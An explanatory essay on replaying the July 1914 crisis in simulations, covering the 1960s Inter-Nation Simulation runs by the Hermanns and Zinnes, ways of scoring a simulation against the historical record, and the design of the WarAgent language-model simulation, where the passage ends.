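# Testing language-model agents against the July 1914 crisis

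## The July crisis and what it would mean to reproduce it

The July crisis of 1914 was the five-week diplomatic and military confrontation that followed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and led to the First World War. It began on 28 June as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. By the night of 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain.

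Political scientists have long used the crisis to test theories of how wars start. Since the 1960s researchers have also tried to replay it, at first with human players and more recently with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In WarAgent and similar simulations, a model plays each government and chooses its actions. The researchers want to know whether the models escalate as the real governments did, which can mean several different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the governments did.

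### The crisis, decision by decision

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France and Russia had a military alliance. Britain had only an understanding with France and Russia, so no treaty of alliance obliged it to join them. The Open University's *The July Crisis* stresses this because the French and Russian governments spent the last days of July waiting to learn what Britain would do. Russia was Serbia's main backer but had no alliance with it.

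On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot the archduke and his wife in Sarajevo. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, wanted to mobilise against Serbia at once, and within days the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, also favoured war. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed it because he expected an attack on Serbia to bring in Russia. Emperor Franz Joseph would not act without German support, and his ministers could not be sure of getting it. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, they knew almost nothing of the mood in Berlin, and the German ambassador in Vienna still had no instructions.

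Berchtold therefore sent an official, Count Hoyos, to Berlin. Emperor Wilhelm II gave his answer on 5 July to the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Szögyény-Marich, who reported it to Berchtold the same day in a top-secret telegram, *The “Blank Check”*. Germany would give full support even if "grave European complications" followed. Wilhelm believed Russia was not ready for war and would think hard before starting one. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise on 6 July, and his telegram to the German ambassador in Vienna is reproduced in Project Rastko's *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*. Germany could realistically have refused, since its leaders had urged restraint towards Serbia as recently as 1913.

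The Austro-Hungarian ministers met on 7 July, and some of them considered a surprise attack. Tisza insisted on demands that Serbia could conceivably accept, while his colleagues wanted demands that it would reject. He gave way on 14 July, a day after an investigator reported finding little evidence that the Serbian government had helped the assassins. The ministers then delayed the ultimatum because the French president and prime minister were about to visit St Petersburg, and Berchtold did not want the French and Russian leaders to discuss it in person. Germany supported Austria-Hungary but may not have followed these decisions closely. Williamson (1993), in *The Consequences of Vienna's Failure to Achieve Surprise in July 1914*, finds that the Germans expected to see the draft well in advance but received it when it was practically a fait accompli.

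Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade, delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July. A Russian diplomat's telegram sent that night, the first document in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), records the forty-eight-hour deadline and Giesl's warning that he would leave if Serbia did not accept the ultimatum in full. Nicholas II, the Russian tsar, advised the Serbs to accept. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, asked Vienna for more time but did not get it.

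Serbia replied on 25 July, accepting most of the demands but refusing to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an investigation on Serbian soil. Historians still disagree about how much the more conciliatory answers conceded. The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, personally delivered the reply to Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade. In Pašić's account, reproduced by the World War I Document Archive, Giesl said he would have to compare the text with his instructions, and a note breaking off relations reached the ministry almost as soon as Pašić had returned there.

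Three days later, on 28 July, Austria-Hungary declared war. Berchtold signed the two-paragraph declaration (available from the Library of Congress), which cited Serbia's failure to reply "in a satisfactory manner". He could have waited, since Conrad's army could not attack until about 12 August and Conrad would have preferred to wait. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had proposed a four-power conference. Even Wilhelm, once he had read the Serbian reply, thought that the reason for war had gone. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a pledge and stop there, but his proposal reached Vienna only after the declaration. Berchtold feared that a delay would give the mediators time to succeed.

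The tsar made the next choice. Russia had begun to mobilise the four military districts facing Austria-Hungary, but Sazonov and the generals told Nicholas that the army had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation and that trying one would disrupt a general mobilisation later. He ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again on the afternoon of 30 July under pressure from Sazonov. Bethmann Hollweg had meanwhile changed course, alarmed by a warning that Britain would probably fight if Germany attacked France. Before dawn on 30 July he sent Vienna two telegrams, five minutes apart, urging negotiation, but Berchtold put off answering.

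German military planning left few options after that. The other powers could mobilise without going to war, but Germany's mobilisation plan included invading Luxembourg and Belgium on the way to France. On 31 July the German government gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia. That afternoon a misleading report from London led Wilhelm to believe that Britain would keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that it could not be done. Italy stayed neutral. The British cabinet remained badly split until Germany demanded passage through Belgium on 2 August, and Britain declared war on Germany two days later.

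| Date in 1914 | Declared by | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary | Serbia |
| 1 August | Germany | Russia |
| 3 August | Germany | France |
| 4 August | Germany | Belgium |
| 4 August | Britain | Germany |
| 5 August | Montenegro | Austria-Hungary |
| 6 August | Austria-Hungary | Russia |
| 6 August | Serbia | Germany |
| 8 August | Montenegro | Germany |
| 12 August | Britain | Austria-Hungary |
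| 12 August | France | Austria-Hungary |

Although Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia began the crisis, Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia five days after Germany did. It was not formally at war with France or Britain until mid-August.

Published lists also differ. wwitoday's *Germany declares war on Russia* reproduces a German-language commemorative sheet from the war years that dates Germany's declaration of war on Belgium to 3 August, Austria-Hungary's on Russia to 5 August and Montenegro's on Austria-Hungary to 11 August. The Open University chronology omits the declarations by Serbia and Montenegro, and Germany's on Belgium. Anyone who scores a simulation against a reference list (the historical facts treated as correct) has to pick one version and say how many days' error is acceptable.

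### Turning the crisis into a simulation

Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, calls the outbreak of war "a linked series of decisions" and argues that decision-makers in every capital saw the hazards. If that is right, a simulation needs decision-makers with real options, and researchers use language models in that role.

A *language-model agent* is a language model that is given a role, a situation and a list of possible actions, and chooses from that list over several rounds. To build one for Russia, a researcher describes the Russian government's army, allies, aims and grievances in ordinary prose. The researcher also writes the list of actions, which might include waiting, sending a message, offering an alliance, issuing an ultimatum, mobilising and declaring war. The researcher then writes similar descriptions for the other powers and supplies a starting event, here the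 assassination.

In each round, a controlling program sends every agent its description and an account of events so far. The model replies with a choice of action, usually with a justification. The program records the choices, works out which ones the other agents could have seen, and starts the next round with an updated account. A *run* is one complete play, from the starting event to the last round. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same set-up can produce different runs. Researchers therefore normally do several runs and report how often each result occurs. They can compare these results with only one historical outcome for 1914, and historians dispute how likely that outcome was.

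Much of what a simulation can reproduce depends on decisions the designer makes before it starts, including the number of roles. If a single agent plays Germany, the simulation leaves out the disagreements among German leaders in late July, and one official cannot alter another's proposal before passing it on. Wilhelm wanted the Austrians to stop at Belgrade, but Bethmann Hollweg passed the proposal on without the parts that told them not to go to war. Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia while Bethmann Hollweg was pressing for talks.

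Similarly, if the action list has a single entry for "mobilise", the Russian agent never faces the choice between partial and general mobilisation that occupied Nicholas for two days. The length of a round matters too. Nearly four weeks passed between the assassination and the ultimatum, but on 30 July only a few hours separated Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams from the Russian order that overtook them. Rounds of a day or a week cannot represent both intervals. A designer could vary the length, but would be using hindsight about when the crisis sped up.

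Information is probably the hardest part to get right. Jelavich, in *When Diplomats Fail*, traces part of the disaster to diplomatic reporting: statesmen judged the assassination from radically different points of view, and their misunderstanding of one another's interests helped to start the war. Agents that all read the same accurate summary each morning would avoid that problem, so to reproduce it a designer has to give each agent a partial and sometimes false account. The German agent would have to believe in early July that Russia would probably stand aside, and the Russian agent would have to hear from the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, as Sazonov did, that Austria-Hungary would take no measure likely to cause a Balkan war.

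### Five levels of match

*Escalation* is a step that raises the level of threat or force between states, such as an ultimatum, a mobilisation or a declaration of war. *Escalation dynamics* are the order, timing and causes of such steps, including how one state's step prompts another's. In Rauchensteiner's example from the last days of July, Russia answered the declaration of war on Serbia with partial mobilisation. Berchtold, evidently under Conrad's influence, then thought it imperative that Austria-Hungary and Germany both mobilise completely. Each general staff was afraid of being second. A simulation might reproduce all of these dynamics, some of them, or only the resulting war.

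*Outcome match* is the loosest test. It requires only that the run end as history did, which for 1914 means a general European war. The causes could be quite different. A run in which Serbia invades Bosnia in the second round and everyone else then enters the war would still match.

*Event match* requires the simulated alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war to be the same as the recorded ones. Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance but stayed out of the war, so a run in which it joins the war on Germany's side has the right outcome but a wrong event. If event match is scored as the percentage of pairs of states that match the record, a high score means little without comparison to a run with no war, because most pairs were not at war with each other. Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Germany, Russia, France, Britain, Belgium and Italy form 28 pairs, and by the end of 6 August declarations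 of war had passed between 7 of them. A run with no war would therefore match the record on 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75 per cent.

For a *sequence match*, the simulated steps must also come in the recorded order and at a comparable pace. In 1914 Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, Germany sent Russia an ultimatum on 31 July, and Germany declared war on 1 August. A simulated Germany that declares war on Russia before Russia has mobilised reverses the order, even if the final list of wars is correct. Sources sometimes disagree about the order of events. The Open University chronology puts Russia's partial mobilisation before Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, while Rauchensteiner's account treats it as a response to that declaration. Both versions have a basis, since Russian ministers approved the measure on 24 and 25 July and announced it on the 28th. But a run that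 puts partial mobilisation first would match only the Open University chronology, and the disagreement bears on which side provoked the other.

*Pattern match* compares relations between variables rather than individual events. The idea comes from the political scientist Dina Zinnes, who compared a simulation with human players to the diplomatic papers of 1914 in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (1966). One of her hypotheses was that the more hostility a state perceives from another, the more hostility it expresses. For example, if German officials in 1914 read more threat into Russian messages than into Italian ones, they should also have written about Russia in a more hostile tone. Zinnes counted a hypothesis as holding in both sets of data when both correlations were statistically significant, whatever their size, so a weak relation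 in the game and a strong one in the archives would count as agreement. She tested the difference between the correlations separately in an appendix. A pattern can also hold in a crisis that ends peacefully, so this level, unlike the others, is independent of the outcome.

The last level is whether the agents act for the same *reasons* as the people they stand for. On 27 July the German government forwarded a British mediation proposal to Vienna. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany opposed the proposal and was passing it on only to keep Britain friendly. An agent that forwards the proposal because it hopes for peace takes the same action for the opposite reason. Researchers can compare an agent's written justification with letters and minutes from 1914, but the justification is also model output and may not be what produced the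 choice.

In practice, a run can match the record at one of these levels and fail at another. Suppose a run follows the record closely up to the evening of 29 July. Nicholas cancels general mobilisation, as he did, but then holds firm against Sazonov the next day; Berchtold accepts the halt in Belgrade; there is no general war. The run fails on outcome, but it reproduces the promise of 5 July, the unacceptable ultimatum, the partly conciliatory reply and the dispute over partial mobilisation, in the right order and perhaps for the right reasons. It seems a better model of the crisis than the run in which Serbia invades Bosnia, which passes on outcome. Outcome match alone is of almost no use to a researcher interested in how governments escalate, especially when everyone knows beforehand that the crisis ended in war.

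### The documentary record

A newspaper archive would supply the dates of the declarations of war, but the stricter tests, of pattern and reasons, require governments' private correspondence. An unusual amount of the correspondence from 1914 has been published.

According to Zinnes, the war brought down the governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, and their successors hurried to publish papers that would discredit the old governments. Britain and France had published nothing comparable, which made them look as if they had something to hide. Revisionist historians accused the two countries of causing the war, and both soon felt compelled to publish most of their documents from the six weeks of the crisis. Zinnes took the 1914 data from these official collections, one for each of the five main powers.

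That explanation fits Russia better than Germany. Mulligan (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, agrees that the Bolsheviks had no wish to defend the tsar's foreign policy and published volumes of incriminating papers. The new German government was in a different position because the peace terms would depend on who was responsible for the war. It let the socialist Karl Kautsky begin work on the Foreign Office files, then had second thoughts and appointed two colleagues, largely to moderate him. In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published *Die Grosse Politik*, a collection of more than forty volumes on the decades before the war. Its editors left out some of Wilhelm's more revealing marginal notes and falsified other documents. A German loan paid for the Austrian collection. Harold Temperley, an editor of the British collection, admitted, "We cannot, of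 course, tell the whole truth."

Later studies of the editing support the same conclusion. Kent (1994), in *Editing Diplomatic Documents*, describes how the editors of *Die Grosse Politik* and similar series had to clear documents with the sponsoring government departments, and how they responded to political pressure. The essays in Wilson's *Forging the Collective Memory* (1996) challenge the objectivity of the collections that most scholarship on the war's origins has relied on.

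The bias affects the recorded sequence of events. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilisation on 31 July in response to Russia's, but a dispatch from St Petersburg in the Yellow Book, the French government's wartime collection, puts Austria-Hungary's order first. A researcher who relied on that dispatch would wrongly fail a run in which Russia mobilised first.

Mulligan points out that historians between the wars generally assumed that foreign ministries had made the key decisions, because those ministries published far more than other departments did. They gave too little weight to soldiers and economic interests. A description of Germany built from diplomatic papers would have the same bias and would make Moltke a minor figure.

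Some evidence is missing. Many important exchanges were spoken, and nobody has found the minutes of the Franco-Russian talks of 20 to 23 July, where the two allies settled how firmly to support Serbia. Berchtold's diary has almost no entries for July, possibly because someone removed them. When Zinnes began work, British law still kept some official papers closed for fifty years.

The worst gap in the documents was for Serbia. Zinnes had almost none, tried to compensate, and conceded that the problem persisted throughout the study. The Serbian government had printed 52 documents in November 1914, chosen to show Austrian aggression, and Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of military intelligence and a central figure in the assassination plot, regularly burned his papers. More documents have since been published. According to 1914-1918-Online, an encyclopedia of the war, some useful diplomatic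 papers appeared between 1924 and 1939, and the important military documents fill thirty-one volumes. A Belgrade edition of Serbian diplomatic documents from 1980 covers July 1914, and Williamson cited from it a telegram that Pašić sent on 18 July to every Serbian mission except the one in Vienna. Williamson added that no one had yet written a study of Serbian decision-making in the crisis. A researcher can therefore check a simulated Serbia's reply to the ultimatum against the real text line by line, but has much less evidence for judging whether it replied that way for Pašić's reasons.

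## Simulations of 1914 with human players in the 1960s

By 1960, Robert North's research group at Stanford University had arranged the published messages of 1914 into a single chronology. Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues at Northwestern University were developing a simulation in which people governed invented nations. Two projects combined the chronology with the simulation. Charles Hermann and Margaret Hermann (1967), in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, tried to set up the simulation to reproduce the July crisis. Dina Zinnes used runs unrelated to 1914 to check whether hostility between the players followed the same patterns as hostility between the real governments.

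### The Inter-Nation Simulation

Guetzkow came to Northwestern in 1957. According to Ward's *Harold Guetzkow* (1995), he got the idea over lunch with atomic physicists, who simulated nuclear reactions to save the expense of running a reactor. He had been wondering how to prevent wars since visiting the battlefields of northern France in 1930.

The Inter-Nation Simulation is a "man-machine" simulation. Krend (1970) uses the term for a mix of people and computers in which the researcher programs certain parts, such as the equations that link one variable to another. Here people make the decisions and formulas calculate some of the consequences. The players who govern a nation divide its resources between consumption, investment and defence. The formulas then calculate how satisfied the leaders' supporters are with their standard of living, and how secure the leaders are in office. Players also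 send messages, form alliances and threaten one another. They start each new period with the calculated results of the last one.

In a replay of 1914, the players' choices matter far more than the formulas, because economic growth could hardly have changed any government's position between the ultimatum of 23 July and the British declaration of war on 4 August. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the players with decision rules and found that the resulting computer model fitted real states better when one period stood for a decade rather than a year. The original simulation also had no geography, a serious omission for 1914 because the German war plan went through Belgium.

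By the mid-1960s, a number of American universities were using the simulation (Coplin, 1966), some for teaching and others for experiments on matters such as the spread of nuclear weapons. Its results were fairly repeatable. *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (1969) compares 21 correlations from one series of runs with the same correlations from a second series, and only two differed by .20 or more. Bremer tested how well the simulation matched the real world, using relationships between three national attributes and fourteen kinds of behaviour. The simulation agreed with real nations in just under half of these relationships, while the version without people agreed in about two-thirds. Human players evidently do not guarantee a realistic simulation, although these relationships concerned general features of states, and behaviour in a crisis might differ.

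### The Hermanns' two runs

Hermann and Hermann ran their version twice at Northwestern in the summer of 1961, as a pilot study for Project Michelson, a US Navy research programme. They had doubted whether such exploratory work deserved publication, but published it six years later because copies of the Navy's report had run out and other scholars were already discussing the runs. They cautioned that the study mainly examined a way of evaluating simulations and did not directly validate their own.

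The players were students who governed five nations representing the five main powers. They worked from an international history, statements of domestic and foreign policy, and personality sketches. They also received real diplomatic messages from 1914 in masked form. This is an early case of *anonymisation*, replacing names and altering details so that players do not recognise the historical event. It is meant to prevent players from using *outcome knowledge*, which is knowledge of how the crisis ended that the people of 1914 could not have had.

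Serbia was not one of the five nations, so no player had to decide how to answer the ultimatum. The runs therefore could not test whether a government in Serbia's position would have accepted more or fewer of the demands.

Hermann and Hermann also tried to match players to particular leaders by personality. They first had to decide which leaders were important. For France they chose Philippe Berthelot, an official with no formal authority to bind his government. The president, the premier and the foreign ministry's political director were away on the mission to Russia, and the acting premier, the minister of justice, was new to foreign affairs and relied heavily on Berthelot. For Austria-Hungary they chose Berchtold and the chief of staff, Conrad. They chose Conrad over Franz Joseph, who was old and convalescent, partly because more biographical material on Conrad was available.

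The choice of leaders for Austria-Hungary probably affected how warlike that team was. Conrad and Berchtold had both favoured war early on, while Franz Joseph held back until he was sure of Germany's support. A designer who picks leaders by how much material they left behind may simulate a different government from the one that made the decisions.

The Hermanns inferred each leader's traits from a sample of texts, using categories from three standard personality questionnaires. They described the traits as only tentative approximations, because the samples were very limited and nobody had checked whether a second coder would find the same traits. If a player matched to Conrad pressed for war, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the matched personality, the masked messages or the student's own view of the situation.

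The effort spent on casting may not have mattered much. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reviewed experiments in which people acted out disputes and researchers used their decisions as forecasts. Across five real situations, role-players were right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions, and experts giving unaided opinions were right in 16 per cent of 172. The little evidence on casting suggested it was not critical, and one review of political role-playing found similar results whether the players were experts or novices.

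Those success rates may not apply to 1914. Armstrong expected role-playing to work best when two parties interact, because a situation with many parties is hard to match. Students at Washington and Lee University's mock conventions tried to predict American presidential candidates and were right on 8 of 12 occasions, the same as opinion polls over that period. Armstrong also warned that researchers who pick past cases may favour those that would surprise experts. *Role Playing* recommends running about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions of the situation, and more if the results vary greatly.

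### Comparing the runs with the record

Hermann and Hermann wrote that data from two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do. They still compared the runs with 1914 in two ways.

One comparison concerned events. They set out the hostile steps of 1914 in order:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders general mobilisation, then cancels it |
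| 30 July | Russia orders it again; France alerts troops along the German border |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary begins general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising |
| 1 August | France and Germany begin general mobilisation; Germany declares war on Russia |

The chronology puts Russia's general mobilisation before Austria-Hungary's, so it avoids the error in the French Yellow Book. However, apart from the tsar's cancellation, it contains only steps towards war. If it were used as a reference list, a player who proposed a conference, as Grey did, or a halt at Belgrade, as Wilhelm did, would earn nothing, even though those proposals were as much a part of the crisis as the mobilisations.

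For the other comparison, which concerned perceptions, coders picked out expressions of hostility and statements about a nation's strength, or capability, in material from the runs. The two variables belong together because a government that thinks itself weaker may hold back, or may fight anyway if it feels threatened enough. Agreement between coders was .82 for hostility and .83 for capability, which is good but shows only that different readers understood the material in much the same way. It has no bearing on the personality traits, or on whether students' hostility resembles that of ministers.

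Hermann and Hermann used a rank-order correlation, the Mann-Whitney U test and the sign test, which all work on ranks or directions and suit small samples. The sign test, for instance, counts how many cases go in the expected direction and ignores the size of the differences. Small samples still limit what such tests can show. If the cases are five nations, all five will go the expected way by chance about 3 per cent of the time (once in 32). At least four will do so about 19 per cent of the time, so a single nation that behaves differently is enough to make the result non-significant.

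The historical data were just as sensitive to whether one country was included. For one analysis, the Hermanns took their 1914 figures from Zinnes but used only the five powers in the simulation. They noted that Zinnes had included Serbia in a similar test and found no significant result. Serbia had the fewest available documents, so its figures may have been unreliable. But leaving it out of a study of hostility in 1914 is awkward, because it was the country Austria-Hungary attacked.

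### Whether the players recognised the crisis

Participants answered a questionnaire about how closely the simulation resembled various past events. Their answers might have shown whether the masking worked, but Hermann and Hermann came to doubt that the question was valid.

The question offered a list of events, and most participants ticked more than one. They could rate an event "exactly alike" or "somewhat alike", and the distance between those ratings was hard to estimate. It was therefore unclear how much more the simulation had reminded them of 1914 than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. The list may also have prompted the answer, and an open question might have produced fewer mentions of the First World War. The alternatives on the list were events that high school students had come up with when they tried out the materials beforehand.

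The questionnaire also had no question about when participants noticed the resemblance to 1914, so it could not separate those who noticed early from those who noticed late. In the run the Hermanns called the M-run, there was some evidence that a messenger had suggested the parallel to several people near the end. Players who first thought of 1914 that late had already made most of their decisions without it in mind, while players who thought of it at the start could have been copying the historical events or trying hard not to.

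When asked the same question, six of the nine messengers across both runs reported a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann thought that the messengers' overall view of events might have made them more aware of it. That explanation is plausible, because a player saw only one nation's share of the correspondence, while the messengers could see threats and alliances forming among all the nations. If it is correct, masking the names gives less protection the more of the crisis a reader can see. A language-model agent that receives a full summary of events every round is closer to the messengers' position than to a player's, which is one reason to check anonymisation in WarAgent separately.

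### Zinnes's comparison

Zinnes avoided the problem of players recognising the 1914 crisis by using data from a simulation that was not based on it. Richard Brody had designed these runs of the Inter-Nation Simulation to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Any agreement with the historical documents would therefore have to come from something that governments in 1914 and players in a nuclear game had in common.

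Brody had already proposed and tested seven of her hypotheses. Several concerned blocs, or groups of allied nations. One was that governments perceive more threat from the opposing bloc than from their own allies, and another was that they express more hostility toward the opposing bloc. A further hypothesis was that perceiving hostility is linked to expressing it.

Dean Pruitt, a psychologist who corresponded with Zinnes, objected that these hypotheses were not independent. If both claims about blocs hold, pairs of nations from opposite blocs rank high on perceived threat and expressed hostility, while allied pairs rank low on both, so perception and expression correlate. Zinnes answered that the correlation does not imply the claims about blocs, since it could also occur under a different pattern of alliances from the one she had used. She kept all the tests and discussed independent versions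 in an appendix. A simple count of successful hypotheses is still misleading, because any simulation with two rival blocs would probably satisfy both claims about blocs and would then produce the correlation almost automatically.

The samples were also small. Brody's seven nations form 42 ordered pairs (A's behaviour towards B and B's towards A count separately), and the tests of differences between blocs used groups of 18 and 24. The groups for the six nations of 1914 were 15 and 16. Each nation appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

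The more serious difficulty was that Zinnes had measured expressed hostility differently in the two sources. For the simulation she had an index based on the psychologist Timothy Leary's system for classifying how people behave towards one another. For 1914 she had counts of how often hostile statements appeared. She could not calculate the index for 1914, because nobody had coded the documents for all the themes it required. She could calculate counts for the simulation, using the three hostility themes that went into the index, and did so:

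| Data | Measured by the Leary index | Measured by counting hostile statements |
|---|---|---|
| Brody's simulation | Supported a number of the hypotheses | Mostly failed to support the same hypotheses |
| 1914 documents | Coding incomplete | Supported almost all the hypotheses that the index supported in the simulation |

The simulation therefore agreed with the historical record when the two were measured differently, but mostly disagreed when the same measure was used for both. Within the simulation, the index had a small negative correlation with each of the counts, although it was built from the same themes. Zinnes called this result paradoxical and could not explain it. Perhaps the index measured how hostile a message was, while the counts measured how much the players wrote. If so, the index might be the better measure for the simulation, but researchers would have to apply it to the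 1914 documents before claiming a match. This problem does not affect hypotheses that involve only perceived threat.

Zinnes also cautioned that 1914 was only one case, and possibly an atypical one because the crisis ended in war. Decision-makers might behave differently in ordinary times, in crises that end peacefully, or in other periods. She called her results only suggestive and also wanted more runs of the simulation.

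Correlations of this kind also leave out the order of messages. If two governments exchange many hostile messages, a correlation cannot show whether the hostility built up gradually or which message provoked which reply. Zinnes took this up with two colleagues the following year. McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, proposed a model of the messages that six countries exchanged over the 38 days before the war. It has three variables, each measured by intensity:

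- R, the hostility of the messages a decision-maker has most recently received
- P, the hostility the decision-maker perceives
- E, the hostility the decision-maker expresses

The new value of P depends only on its previous value and on R. The new value of E depends only on its previous value and on the current P. This is a Markov model, meaning that the next state depends on the present one and not on the history that led to it.

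Suppose, using invented figures, that a German official who receives a mild message from Russia has a 60 per cent chance of thinking Russia hostile if the official already thought so, and a 20 per cent chance if not. In a simpler "zero-order" model the two chances would be equal, because only the message would matter. The preliminary tests that McClure and colleagues describe concern this difference. They hold R constant to see whether earlier perception still matters, hold P constant to see whether earlier expression still matters, and then check whether R and P have effects of their own.

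The model allows a stricter comparison between a simulation and 1914 than a single correlation does. A researcher could estimate the same transition probabilities from simulated messages and see whether suspicion persists as long as it did in the archival record. But the model has only one step of memory, so Wilhelm's promise of 5 July, which still mattered three weeks later, can matter in it only through the hostility that officials currently perceive or express.

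### Validity for a purpose

None of this work established whether the Inter-Nation Simulation was valid in general. Charles Hermann argued in a separate 1967 essay that a simulation could be fairly valid for one purpose and strikingly unsatisfactory for another. In *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973) later defined a theory as valid with respect to a purpose to the extent that it achieves that purpose. They counted simulations as one type of theory, and their list of purposes includes prediction, teaching, constructing hypotheses and exploring worlds that do not exist.

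Hermann's essay also set out five standards of validity, which Thorson (1974) examined one by one in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*. Internal validity requires runs with the same inputs to produce similar results. Face validity is a first impression of realism. Variable-parameter validity requires the simulation's variables to correspond to things in the world. The last two, event validity and hypothesis validity, are closest to the comparisons with 1914. Event validity covers outcome match and event match, and hypothesis validity is roughly pattern match.

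Thorson objected that both internal and event validity assume that the same causes nearly always have the same effects. If the chain of events that led to war in 1914 had a probability of only .3, a perfectly faithful simulation run twice would miss it both times in 49 per cent of cases and reproduce it both times in only 9 per cent. A simulation that produced it every time would match the record better but overstate how likely the war was. The political scientist Sidney Verba, who had discussed the Hermanns' runs in 1964, had already pointed out that chance might operate in both the simulation and the real world. Thorson concluded that high event validity was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid simulation.

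Outcomes can still be useful evidence if there are enough runs. If the recorded chain had a probability of .3, ten runs would all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time, so ten failures would be a reason to doubt either the simulation or the probability. Two runs are too few to justify that doubt, however they ended.

Even a close match with history may not show that a simulation has the right causes. Hermann and colleagues described overdetermined events, in which several factors were present and any one of them could have produced the outcome. If German fears of Russian rearmament and the mobilisation timetables were each enough to cause a general war, a simulation with only the timetables would still end in one. Their remedy was to test the theory on many occasions, some of which would lack the other factors, but they recognised that wars between states may be too rare for this. They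 also observed that scholars are more likely to check their methods of observation when a forecast fails than when it succeeds, so researchers have less incentive to look for errors in a simulation that ends in war as expected.

For some purposes, a simulation only needs to produce the same outputs as the real system from the same inputs. Thorson distinguished this from a closer correspondence, in which the internal changes that lead to the outputs also match. He thought that anyone using a simulation to choose real policies would probably want at least the closer kind, because a new policy changes the conditions under which the old outputs appeared. The main efforts to validate the Inter-Nation Simulation had tried to establish only the looser kind.

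## WarAgent: language-model agents replay the start of the war

The Hermanns ran their version of 1914 only twice, so they could not tell whether an ending was unusual or typical. Simulations with language-model agents need no students, so researchers can run more of them. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) did seven runs with each of three models. They described their system as the first to simulate historical events with several language-model agents. WarAgent also replays the start of the Second World War and the Warring States period in ancient China.

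The three models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Claude-2 from Anthropic, all long superseded. Nobody appears to have published a replay of 1914 with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent papers are *From Script to Stage* (2025), which replays the Cuban missile crisis with GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which puts GPT-5.2 and other newer models into an invented nuclear crisis. WarAgent is therefore a poor guide to what current models would do in 1914, but researchers still cite it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions it as the historical approach to simulating conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (2025) credits it with showing that models given suitable background can form diplomatic relations close to the historical ones, though whether it showed that depends largely on how WarAgent's scores work.

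### How a run works

WarAgent has one agent each for Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Unlike the Hermanns' version, it includes Serbia. It leaves out Belgium and Italy, so it cannot replay two important decisions of 1914: Germany's demand for passage through Belgium and Italy's choice to stay out of its allies' war.

Each agent has a profile covering leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policy and public morale. Some of the profile is numerical, such as Britain's 530,000 soldiers, 2.7 million tons of warships, 46 million people and 13.6 per cent of the world's output. The rest is descriptive, such as France's desire for revenge after losing Alsace-Lorraine, and some of it relies heavily on hindsight. Hua and colleagues anonymised the material by calling the countries "Country B", "Country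 G" and so on, and by changing the murdered archduke to a king. They also tested whether the models were recalling the real war anyway.

The starting event is more damning for Serbia than the real one was. The simulation presents it as common knowledge that Serbia "sent assassins". In July 1914, Austria-Hungary's own investigator had little evidence of that, and the other governments could doubt it. An Austro-Hungarian agent whose king has been killed by a foreign government has a much better case for war than Berchtold had.

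The instructions are also biased towards war. They tell the model that it is "playing a virtual war game" and should maximise its country's chances of winning and surviving. Further prompts ask it to identify potential allies and enemies, recommend actions and draw a conclusion about the situation. In one example, the French agent names Britain and the United States as possible allies and Germany and Austria-Hungary as possible enemies. It then recommends an alliance with Britain, talks with Austria-Hungary and a non-intervention treaty with the United States.

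The agents can do seven kinds of thing:

- wait
- order general mobilisation
- declare war
- request, accept, publish or betray a military alliance
- do the same with a non-intervention treaty
- do the same with a peace agreement
- send a message

Some actions are public, so every agent learns of them, and others reach only the country concerned. A request for an alliance needs an answer, while a declaration of war does not.

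Each country has a second agent, called the secretary, that checks its moves before they take effect. The secretary looks for actions that are not on the list, wrong formatting and basic contradictions, such as accepting an alliance that nobody has offered. The country agent and its secretary can exchange up to four rounds of suggestions and revisions, after which the secretary rewrites the move itself.

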